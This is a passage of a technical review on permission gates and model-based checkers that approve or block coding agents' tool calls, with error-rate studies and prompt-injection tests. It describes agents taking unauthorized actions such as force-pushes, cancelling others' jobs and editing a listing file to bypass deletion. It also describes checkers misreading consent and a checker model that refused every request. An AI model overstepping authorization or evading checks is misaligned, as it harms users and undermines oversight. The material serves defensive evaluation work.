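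The answer must also come from someone entitled to give it. If the contractor is asked whether the file is internal, the contractor can authorize the email by giving the wrong answer. The user or the file's owner should answer instead, through a verified account. Hossain and colleagues add that the gate should apply an approval only to the exact arguments the person reviewed, and check again if those arguments change. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for one recipient and send the file to another.

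Approval prompts often omit what a reviewer needs to know to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found 31 in which the prompts showed a command but not its effects. A prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Reviewing more carefully doesn't necessarily help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people, participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not they found the defects.

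A gate can choose its questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty once it has the answer. If $G$ is what the gate wants to know, $x$ the evidence so far, $Q$ the question and $A$ the answer, the gain is

$$I(G;A\mid Q,x)=\mathbb{E}\big[H(G\mid x)-H(G\mid x,Q,A)\big],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For permissions, $G$ should be the verdict, since learning the requester's role, for example, is no help when the policy permits the email either way.

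Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions of this kind during simulated retail and airline customer service. Because calculating the gain over every possible goal and answer would take too much computation, they rewarded each question by how much the answer raised the probability the model gave to the user's true goal, which they knew from the benchmark. Asking nothing earned zero. During training, the simulated user revealed details only in response to specific, relevant questions, so vague questions earned little.

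Across five agents, the trained model raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and the success rate fell slightly, to 23.0%. In another test, success rose with the number of questions allowed, then leveled off or fell. Deng and colleagues suggest that unnecessary questions distract the agent.

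A permission gate couldn't use this system unchanged. The system asks its questions after a tool has returned a result, which is too late if the tool sends email. It also measures whether the agent completes the user's task, not whether the user is allowed to authorize that task.

Deciding when to ask is a separate skill from asking useful questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, rewarded a question-answering model for useful questions and separately penalized it for asking about clear queries or failing to ask about ambiguous ones. On financial questions, the larger of their two models asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous queries and 26.0% of clear ones. A model that relied on prompting alone asked about clear queries more often (41.0%) than ambiguous ones (32.9%). But if 16% of queries are ambiguous, as in that dataset, about 61% of the trained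 model's clarification requests would still concern clear queries.

A gate also shouldn't treat repeated approvals as approval of future requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that people may keep clicking "allow" out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. A permanent rule based on those clicks would extend any mistaken approvals to cases that nobody reviews.

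### Permitting a narrower action

The gate can often allow part of what the agent wants to do. It can give the agent read-only access to a database, restrict a search to one folder, or save an email as a draft. If a narrower action has a loss of $L'$ when the request is unauthorized and $B'$ when it is authorized, its expected loss is

$$pL'+(1-p)B'.$$

If drafting the contractor's email has a loss of 0.5 when the email is unauthorized and a loss of 2 from the delay when it is authorized, the expected loss of drafting is about 1.2, compared with 4.9 for blocking the email. This assumes that the draft stays unsent until someone determines whether sending it is allowed. If the user sends drafts as automatically as Anthropic's testers approved commands, unauthorized emails will still go out, only later.

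Read-only access doesn't prevent the premature reads that Zhao and Lin found, so a gate may also have to limit which records the agent can read.

Errico's AARM specification includes a "modify" outcome, which lets the gate narrow an action by changing a call's arguments before the call runs. For example, the gate could remove an outside recipient or, like the per-field gates described earlier, restore a trusted value. Errico also recommends issuing credentials that cover only the current operation, so an agent allowed to read a record would have no credential for changing it.

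A person can also change the action before it runs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a feature of Amazon's Bedrock Agents that returns control to a person, who can change the parameters or add information. OpenAI's Operator has a "watch mode", which requires the user to actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email. Watching may give the user more context than a single prompt, but it takes up the time the agent was supposed to save.

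### Stepping up and deferring

AARM has two more outcomes for when the gate shouldn't yet allow even a narrower action. "Step up" pauses the action until a designated person approves it. "Defer" suspends the action when evidence is missing or contradictory and more evidence might settle the decision without a person.

Under the specification, a gate must defer an action in any of these situations:

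- A policy rule depends on a fact that the session doesn't yet contain.
- Rules with the same priority give conflicting decisions.
- The gate produces a confidence score, and it falls below the operator's threshold.

Suppose the software verifies that a message requesting the contact file came from a colleague's account, but a security scan suggests that someone has taken over the account. One rule permits emailing the file and another forbids it. The gate can defer the email while it requests a fresh login with a hardware key, which security engineers call step-up authentication. This replaces a doubtful inference about the sender with an attested fact. AARM uses "step up" only for human approval, but a gate can combine the two by requiring the approver to log in again.

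AARM requires the gate to defer any action that depends on the result of a deferred action, but recommends letting independent actions continue. The assistant could still prepare a meeting agenda, for instance, but not record that it had sent the contact file. If too many deferred actions accumulate, the gate must deny new ones. When a deferral times out, the gate must deny the action by default and may never allow it just because nobody answered.

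Under these rules, an unanswered request doesn't count as approval, but Errico doesn't test them and lists fatigue from approvals and deferrals as an open problem. A gate that defers half of an agent's actions would be safe but not very useful. Deferral works best when a lookup or verification will soon resolve the doubt. If nothing can resolve it, blocking the action immediately lets the agent try something else.

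### Running a command before approving it

The gate can find out what some actions do by running them and undoing them if necessary. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built CAPER, a system that does this for coding agents. Their example is the command `make clean && make`, which normally removes generated files and rebuilds a program. In one project, however, the build instructions also delete the source code and its history, so the same command needs a different decision there.

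CAPER handles each command in four steps:

1. It saves a snapshot of the container, an isolated environment that holds the agent's workspace.
2. It runs the command there with network access disabled, records what happens, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It summarizes the effects, including changed files, attempted connections and reads of credentials. A separate language model compares this report with the user's task and the conversation so far.
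4. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes and releases the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why it blocked the command.

An approved command runs only once, so what takes effect is what the model judged. The report is also short, with a median size of 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the full record of system activity.

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on 682 coding tasks that involve only shell commands. The tasks came from SABER, a benchmark in which a normal-looking request can lead to harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with CAPER, 19.7% without any approval system, and at least 14.8% with each of the six existing systems. CAPER also reduced the share of tasks completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%, and the agent declined or paused more often.

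They also built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, to test whether an approver could distinguish harmful commands from harmless ones that look identical. It has 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Harm occurred in 7.8% of dangerous tasks with CAPER, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for the existing systems. Changing only the evidence given to CAPER's approver showed where the improvement came from:

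| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them in a trial run, but the approver still blocked most of the harmless commands. The trial run removed nearly all of those false blocks. Without it, the approver's input didn't contain the deciding fact, which was also the problem for the models in SudoBench that received no authorization context.

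The results may somewhat overstate CAPER's performance. Wu and colleagues designed YoloFS-Ext and revised SABER's scoring to remove false positives, although CAPER also had the lowest harm rate under the original scoring. They ran one of the six existing systems, Claude Code's automated checker, with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its results don't represent Anthropic's normal setup. No attacker in either benchmark tried to evade CAPER, for example by writing a tool that detects the trial run or delays its harm until later.

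The extra time is small. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the effects report. The snapshot and related steps added about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one.

### Why undoing later is weaker

A system can also let the agent continue and undo mistakes afterward. YoloFS, the file system introduced in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it reverse them. When Wu and colleagues tested this design, the agent reversed a change in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and three of those still ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36 tasks, and 33 of those ended in harm.

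Being able to undo an action reduces $L$ only if someone notices the mistake in time. If a wrong action causes a loss of 1,000 when left in place and 1 when undone, and someone notices two-thirds of mistakes in time, the expected loss is still about 334. An operator who assumes that every reversible mistake will be reversed would set $L$ at 1 and allow far too many actions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether an action is recoverable. This could help people save their attention for permanent actions, provided the software has checked that recovery will work. For example, it would need to check that a backup exists before labeling a file deletion recoverable.

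### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollback restores the state that the gate controls, but some effects leave that state:

| Action | What the gate can do first | What remains possible afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Delete project files | Run the command on a snapshot | Restore the files |
| Email the contact file | Save a draft | Ask the recipient to delete it |
| Share the file through a link | Limit access to named people | Revoke the link, but not downloaded copies |
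| Pay an invoice | Prepare the payment without releasing it | Try to recover the money |
| Show a password to the agent | Withhold the command's output | Change the password |

Disclosure is the clearest example of harm that can't be reversed, because restoring a file doesn't erase what someone has learned from it. On SABER, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS, slightly more than the 19.7% without any approval system. Wu and colleagues attribute this to credentials that had already left the workspace.

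CAPER avoids some disclosures by disabling the network and withholding output until the approver has decided. If the approver blocks a command that prints a password, the agent never receives the password. But CAPER covers only shell commands, and an approved command that needs an outside service must eventually contact the real one. Wu and colleagues suggest sending trial traffic to a recording proxy, a program that logs each request and returns a placeholder response. The approver could then see what the command would send, but not how the real service would respond or what the recipient would do with the data.

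## Model-based permission checkers in coding agents

Several coding agents now use a second language model to answer permission prompts in the user's place. This permission checker reads the proposed tool call and part of the conversation, then allows or blocks the call. It rarely interrupts users during routine work, and it stops many dangerous actions. But when users didn't state the limits of a task, the checkers in three widely used products blocked authorized and unauthorized actions at similar rates.

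### What Claude Code's checker reviews

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker that reviews only a minority of the agent's tool calls. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search code, run without a check. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked, because the user can review them through version control. The checker reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file operations outside the project.

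The checker also reviews tasks that the agent hands to a subagent, a second agent working for the first. Inside the subagent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorized. The checker therefore has to catch an unauthorized task at the handoff, while it can still compare the task with the user's actual request.

The user's permission rules apply before the checker runs. Auto mode suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that approves every command starting with `python`. Narrower allow rules still apply, and the checker doesn't review the calls they approve. Anthropic warns that a narrow rule can still approve a command with a destructive argument, and offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the checker.

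### How it decides what the user authorized

The checker's instructions treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In one example from Anthropic, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent lists the branches on the shared server and tries to delete those that match a pattern. The checker should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

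Anthropic divides the blocking rules into hard and soft rules. Hard rules, such as the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply even if the user asks for the action. Soft rules cover destructive actions that the user can authorize by describing them specifically. A request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does.

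By default, the checker trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already linked to it. Operators can add other trusted services by describing them in ordinary prose. The checker also reads `CLAUDE.md`, a file of standing instructions for the project, so an instruction there such as "never force push" influences both the agent and the checker.

### Why it doesn't read tool outputs

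The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose because the agent might argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user already approved it. It removes tool outputs because that is where prompt injections usually arrive. If a web page contains an instruction to upload a password file, the checker never sees the page but can still recognize that the user didn't ask for the upload. Separate software scans tool outputs before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

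Anthropic also tested the checker with other combinations of inputs. Adding the agent's prose and the tool outputs made the checker worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user would approve. Removing the user's messages as well as the outputs gave the lowest miss rate, but the checker then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design also hides some reliable facts from the checker. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job `abc123`. The cluster's job list shows who owns that job, but the checker can't see the list because it is a tool output. The checker therefore can't determine whether the agent found the ID there or made it up, and it can't look up the owner.

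### Two stages and a way to recover

The checker first runs as a quick filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err toward blocking. Calls that pass the filter run without a second check. If the filter flags a call, the same model processes the same input again and writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to allow the call.

When the checker blocks a call, Claude Code gives the agent the reason and instructs it to look for a safer approach without working around the block. A false block therefore usually leads to a retry instead of a failed task. But after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and the user takes over. If the agent is running without an interface, Claude Code ends the process instead. If the checker returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the call.

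Anthropic's results from March 2026 show what the reasoning stage gains and loses:

| | Authorized calls blocked, real traffic | Overeager actions missed, real sessions | Data leaks missed, synthetic cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning stage | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |

For every 1,000 authorized calls, the reasoning stage prevents about 81 false blocks. For every 1,000 overeager actions, it releases about 104 that the filter had caught. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common unauthorized calls are. Let $q$ be their share of the calls reviewed, and let $L$ and $B$ again be the losses from a wrong permission and a wrong block. The reasoning stage reduces the expected loss if

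$$(1-q)\times 0.081\,B>q\times 0.104\,L,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{q}{1-q}<0.78\,\frac{B}{L}.$$

With the contact file's losses of $L=1000$ and $B=10$, the stage is worthwhile if fewer than about one call in 130 is unauthorized. If a false block causes only a brief retry, $B$ might be 1, and the limit falls to about one in 1,300. An operator with risky traffic might therefore prefer the filter alone, though these figures are rough because the two error rates come from different data.

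### Misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push. In other cases, it treated a single earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewriting the instructions, but every fix made the checker worse overall.

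A better detector of dangerous commands would therefore prevent few of these misses. The checker needs to estimate more accurately how much the user authorized, which is harder because the evidence is often a vague phrase.

The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later review flagged it. About nine got past the checker, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The sample leaves out unauthorized actions that nobody noticed, and those may also be harder for a checker to recognize.

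### Changes since March 2026

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, newer versions make it the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions generally, unless a setting changes it, so many users now rely on the checker without having chosen it.

Before the August change, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the checker against some of these attacks, and Apollo tested it again on others that it had withheld from Anthropic. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

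Most of the improvement came from giving the checker more facts about its surroundings. For instance, before a command that could discard uncommitted changes, Claude Code now shows the checker what those changes are. Anthropic also added a check on whether code is going to a public or private repository. But according to the configuration guide, the checker assumes a repository is private unless its name, its host or something else the checker can read indicates otherwise, and it doesn't receive the output of commands that look up whether the repository is public.

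The 7% figure applies to attacks designed to defeat the checker, so it isn't evidence that the 17% miss rate on overeager actions has fallen. The policy has also changed since March, when Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block. The current guide allows it by default in the working repository.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This agrees with the earlier experiment, in which the checker stopped far more dangerous commands than paid testers did, but it is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode, and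 some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

### Codex, Qwen Code and Kiro

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's checker reviews an action only when the agent requests one that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Unlike Claude Code's checker, it reads tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, and it can run read-only commands to find missing facts, though it rarely does.

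*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The checker approved 713 of the other 720 and blocked seven. The agent found a safer alternative after four of those blocks and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720.

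On synthetic tests, the checker caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, reveal secrets or upload data. The catch rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although many of the extra misses were minor. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead the checker into approving commands, and they warn against treating it as a guarantee of security. The checker does not review actions that the sandbox permits, even harmful ones.

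In tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, 5.83% of prompt injections succeeded against Codex with its checker on, and none succeeded against Claude Code with auto mode. Without the checkers, 19.03% succeeded against Codex and an average of 0.09% succeeded against the latest Claude models. Codex's checker therefore cut successful attacks by about 69%, while the Claude models resisted nearly every attack on their own, which left few for Anthropic's checker to stop. The tests covered versions from July, and OpenAI released a new version of its checker soon afterward.

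Like Claude Code, Qwen Code has a quick filter followed by a reasoning stage, exempts edits inside the project and withholds tool outputs from the checker. According to Qwen Code's *Auto Mode*, the filter takes about 0.3 seconds and the reasoning stage takes three to five seconds. For tools from outside developers, the checker receives only the tool's name unless the developer has chosen to share the arguments, so it blocks most of these calls. After three blocks in a row, Qwen Code asks the user about the next call.

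The checker in Amazon's Kiro allows actions it judges safe, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user when it is uncertain. Giri and Raina report a week of use inside Amazon in which fixed rules settled about 70% of actions. Of the actions the checker reviewed, about 97% ran without a prompt, 2% went to the user and under 1% were blocked. At these rates, the checker would send about 60 of every 10,000 total actions to the user. The feature is off by default.

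These figures show that the checkers seldom interrupt people. They don't show how many of the approved actions were unauthorized.

### A test with unstated scope

Agents often proceed when an instruction is vague, so a permission checker has to detect when they have guessed its meaning wrong. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on underspecified requests to operate software systems and found that between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

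*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they could cover and whether they involve a production system. An answer key lists the items the agent may change, and there are always similar items nearby that it must leave alone. For example, a request might concern "my stale job for ticket 4812" when a colleague has a job with almost the same name.

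They ran Claude Code with auto mode on every request and judged each action that changed something:

| Actions | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the checker reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that skipped the checker | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The miss rate and false-block rate add up to about 101% for all actions and 102% for the actions the checker reviewed, which is no better than the 100% expected from random blocking.

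A separate weakness is that file edits inside the project don't go to the checker. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the file that listed them. The simulated environment made this easy by keeping its records in the project folder. With a real cloud storage service, editing a local list wouldn't delete anything. But some real projects keep live system settings in project files, and an unreviewed edit to one of those could have the same effect as a dangerous command.

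The checker was stricter but no more accurate when the stakes were higher. When requests involved production systems, its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, but its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the checker and 29.7% without it.

A language model applied the answer key to each action. A person who independently judged 50 of the actions agreed with the model on 44. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. The test used one agent model and simulated tools, and Ji and colleagues present it as a stress test, not an estimate for ordinary use.

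### Three products on the same requests

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues gave the same requests to newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The results for Claude Code appeared earlier as an example of the two error rates. The other two products had higher miss rates:

| Product | Unauthorized actions allowed | Authorized actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
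| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged actions proposed by its own product's agent, so the table doesn't rank the checkers. None of them blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones.

When the request named its target, 3% of requests led to an unauthorized action in Qwen Code, and none did in Claude Code or Codex. The rates were higher when the request gave a range of tickets and didn't include the word "my": 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code, and 75% for Codex.

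Of the 143 unauthorized actions, 132 broke rules missing from both the request and the tool outputs. These rules limited the agent to items with a particular owner or in a particular environment or part of the software. The answer key therefore often includes limits that the request doesn't, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a mechanical application of the limits in each request. For example, if a user asks an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" in a range of tickets, the key permits only the user's own jobs to be cancelled. A checker could reasonably read the request as covering a colleague's jobs too.

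The missing rules don't fully explain the checkers' failures. Under Anthropic's instructions, vague requests don't authorize destructive actions, and changing jobs the agent didn't create is a reason to block. A checker that followed those instructions would have stopped at least some of these actions even without the answer key's rules. But it would have needed information about who owned each job, and Claude Code doesn't give the checker the outputs that show this.

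### Stronger models and more context

To find out whether a stronger model would help, Yang and colleagues sent the recorded requests to each product's usual checker model and to a stronger model from the same company. With Codex, the usual model missed 77 of the 84 unauthorized actions and the stronger one missed 82. With Qwen Code, the usual model missed 25 of 35 and the stronger one missed 26.

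With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as its checker, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one out of 24, but only because Claude Code blocks an action when its checker gives no verdict. The model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the reasoning stage. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

Yang and colleagues then gave nine models, in ten configurations, the same checking instructions and the same 227 actions. The configurations missed between 29% and 87% of unauthorized actions. The one that best separated authorized from unauthorized actions still missed 29% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 30% of the authorized ones.

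More context reduced false blocks but not misses. The average miss rate was 58% with the standard input, 62% with tool outputs added, and 59% with both tool outputs and facts such as each item's owner and status. The false-block rate fell from 25% to 16%. The effect varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 80% of unauthorized actions with the standard input and 56% with everything added, while GPT-5.6 Luna got worse, going from 36% to 53%.

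The extra facts didn't help because a checker also needs a policy to judge them against. A checker that learns a job belongs to a colleague has no reason to block its cancellation unless it also knows that the user may cancel only their own jobs.

### Stating the scope

Yang and colleagues next added one statement of scope to each request. For a cleanup task, it might say that the agent may delete only files in the development environment that belong to a user called Alex and to the login component. The statement gave conditions and didn't list the permitted files, so the checker still had to apply it. Each product's checker then judged the same recorded actions again:

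| Product | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | False-block rate before | False-block rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The "before" rates differ slightly from those in the live runs because a checker can judge the same action differently each time. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. The range for Codex covers two runs.

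The scope statements reduced both kinds of error because they supplied the fact that distinguished authorized actions from unauthorized ones. A stricter threshold would have reduced one kind of error but increased the other.

Across the ten model configurations, the scope statements cut the average miss rate from 58% to 9%. Extra context also became useful once the scope was stated. Adding tool outputs lowered the miss rate to 2%, and adding facts about each item lowered it to 1%. Tool outputs helped most with job cancellations, where the command contains only a job number. With the scope stated, checkers missed 60% of unauthorized cancellations without the outputs and 4% with them.

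This complicates the case for withholding tool outputs, because an output that could carry an attack can also contain the only evidence of who owns a job. A product could use ordinary software to look up the owner and pass only that fact to the checker, much as Claude Code now does with unsaved changes.

The agents changed their behavior even more than the checkers did. When all three products ran the 128 tasks again with the scope stated, no agent proposed an unauthorized action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, unauthorized changes remained at the end of 13 tasks for Claude Code, 54 for Codex and 24 for Qwen Code. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code. Qwen Code left many tasks unfinished because it repeatedly tried to write to memory files that it had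 no permission to change.

These are probably best-case results, because Yang and colleagues derived the scope statements from the answer key. Each was therefore correct and contained every rule needed to label the actions. A real user might remember to say "only my jobs" but forget to exclude production systems. The experiment didn't test partial or mistaken statements, or measure how much work it takes to write good ones. Rules about ownership and environments apply to many tasks, though, so a team could write them once in a standing file such as `CLAUDE.md`.

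### When low risk overrides missing authorization

Even with complete scope statements, the three products' checkers missed 26 of the 143 unauthorized actions, counting only the first of the two Codex runs. They missed six because the deciding fact was in a tool output that the checker didn't receive. In seven, the checker approved an action because the risk was low or the effect was reversible. Three involved commands that changed nothing, and the records for the other ten don't contain enough of the checker's reasoning to identify a cause.

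Codex's second run shows how a lower risk rating can lead to a wrong approval. Its checker rates each action on how well the user authorized it and how much harm it could do. Without the scope statements, the checker rated 74 of the 84 unauthorized actions as authorized. With them, it rated only six as authorized and gave 76 a low authorization rating, so it mostly applied the new rules when rating authorization. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible, limited or small.

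This partly reflects the product's design. OpenAI says the checker approves an action if it is low-risk, or if it is high-risk and the user has sufficiently authorized it. Under that rule, authorization matters only for high-risk actions.

The expected-cost rule also allows some doubtful actions when little is at stake, but it is much less lenient. If an action has a 95% chance of being unauthorized and nobody is available to ask, allowing it is better than blocking it only when

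$$0.95\,L<0.05\,B,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L<\frac{B}{19}.$$

The harm from a wrong permission must be less than a nineteenth of the harm from a wrong block. Canceling a colleague's job is unlikely to meet that condition. The user can start the job again, but the colleague may already have lost hours of computation.

If Codex had blocked every action with a low authorization rating, it would have missed six of the 84 unauthorized actions in that run (7%) instead of 22 (26%). It might also have blocked more authorized actions, since some of those could have received low ratings too. A less drastic change would be to let Codex approve an action for being low-risk when the scope is unclear, but never when the action breaks a stated rule.

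### Why the miss rates differ so much

Anthropic's miss rate of 17% and the 54–93% that Yang and colleagues found measure different things:

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | Yang and colleagues, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 52 overeager actions from real employee sessions | 143 actions from deliberately ambiguous tasks |
| What made them unauthorized | An employee refused them or a later review flagged them | An answer key, usually because of an unstated rule |
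| What the user had said | Messages from a real working session | A short request that often left out the scope |
| Product | Claude Code | Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code |

Anthropic's cases include actions that look dangerous in themselves, such as a force-push or a change to shared infrastructure. In the benchmark, a forbidden command can differ from a permitted one only in its job number. The checkers also used different models, and both studies have few unauthorized actions per product.

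Neither figure is the miss rate for coding agents in general, because the lower one leaves out unauthorized actions that nobody noticed and the higher one comes from tasks designed to be ambiguous. An operator can better judge which applies by looking at what users type. Agents will propose few unauthorized actions if users usually name the item they want changed, but the benchmark is the closer match if users write requests like "clean up the old jobs" on a system they share with colleagues.

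## Errors over long sessions and after conditions change

A permission checker's error rates are per call, but an agent may make hundreds of calls in one session, so even a small rate can lead to several errors. A series of permitted calls can also do harm that no single call would. Measured rates go out of date when permissions, tools or models change.

### From calls to sessions

In March 2026, Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17% for Claude Code's checker. Suppose the checker reviews 500 authorized calls in a session, and its errors are independent, so that one false block makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance of at least one false block is

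$$1-(1-0.004)^{500}\approx 87\%.$$

The average session would have two, so a product that ended the session at every block would be almost unusable for long tasks.

Now suppose an agent proposes three separate unauthorized actions, and the checker's errors on them are also independent. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-0.17)^{3}\approx 43\%.$$

The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 30%. Over that range, the chance of at least one miss in three proposals is between 22% and 66%.

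How often the checker is right when it blocks a call depends on how common unauthorized calls are. This calculation doesn't require independent errors, because it uses only averages, but it assumes that both rates apply to the same traffic. If one call in 1,000 is unauthorized, 100,000 calls include 100 unauthorized ones, and the checker blocks 83 of them. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 authorized calls. The share of blocks that are correct is therefore

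$$\frac{83}{83+400}\approx 17\%,$$

which matches the miss rate only by coincidence. If one call in 100 were unauthorized, the share would be 68%.

The checker makes almost five false blocks for each correct one. It is still useful, since only about 17 of the 99,517 calls it allows are unauthorized. But an operator who suspended agents after a single block would mostly suspend agents that had done nothing wrong.

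### When errors cluster

Errors within a session are rarely independent, because the calls share a user, a project and a set of instructions. For example, a checker that misreads something about a project can wrongly block ten similar calls. If all false blocks came in groups of ten, the average could still be two per session, but the chance of a session having at least one would fall from 87% to 20%. The affected sessions would probably reach Claude Code's limit on repeated blocks.

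Session records can help distinguish these patterns. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, one engineering team reports that about 10% of its session transcripts included a block. If errors were independent and affected 0.4% of reviewed calls, we would expect that share in sessions averaging about 26 reviewed calls. A higher average would suggest that errors cluster or that the error rate is below 0.4%. However, the team's figure also includes correct blocks, and the article doesn't give session lengths.

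Clustered errors have a similar effect on unauthorized actions. Suppose an agent told to "clean up the PR" proposes three unauthorized force-pushes, and the checker has a 17% chance of wrongly allowing each one. If its decisions are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 43%. If it makes the same decision on all three because it reads the instruction the same way each time, that chance falls to 17%, but whenever one gets through, all three do. The average number of misses is 0.51 in both cases.

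If an agent changes its approach each time it is blocked, its later proposals may be harder to judge. The miss rate could then rise with each attempt, and the chance that at least one proposal gets through could exceed 43%.

*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) points out that accurate probabilities for single calls don't determine the probability that a session includes an unauthorized call. If each of ten calls has a 1% chance of being unauthorized, the chance that at least one is unauthorized can be anywhere from 1% to 10%, depending on how often unauthorized calls occur in the same session. An operator who wants to limit harm per session has to measure whole sessions.

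### Adding a second checker

Correlation also limits how much a second checker helps. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checkers on 560 actions that they should have blocked. One checker consisted of 174 text-matching rules, and the others were language models that judged the same text. Two of the pairs show the difference:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint miss rate if independent | Observed joint miss rate |
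|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts these results into an equivalent number of independent checkers. If $P$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the separate rates, that number is

$$n=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

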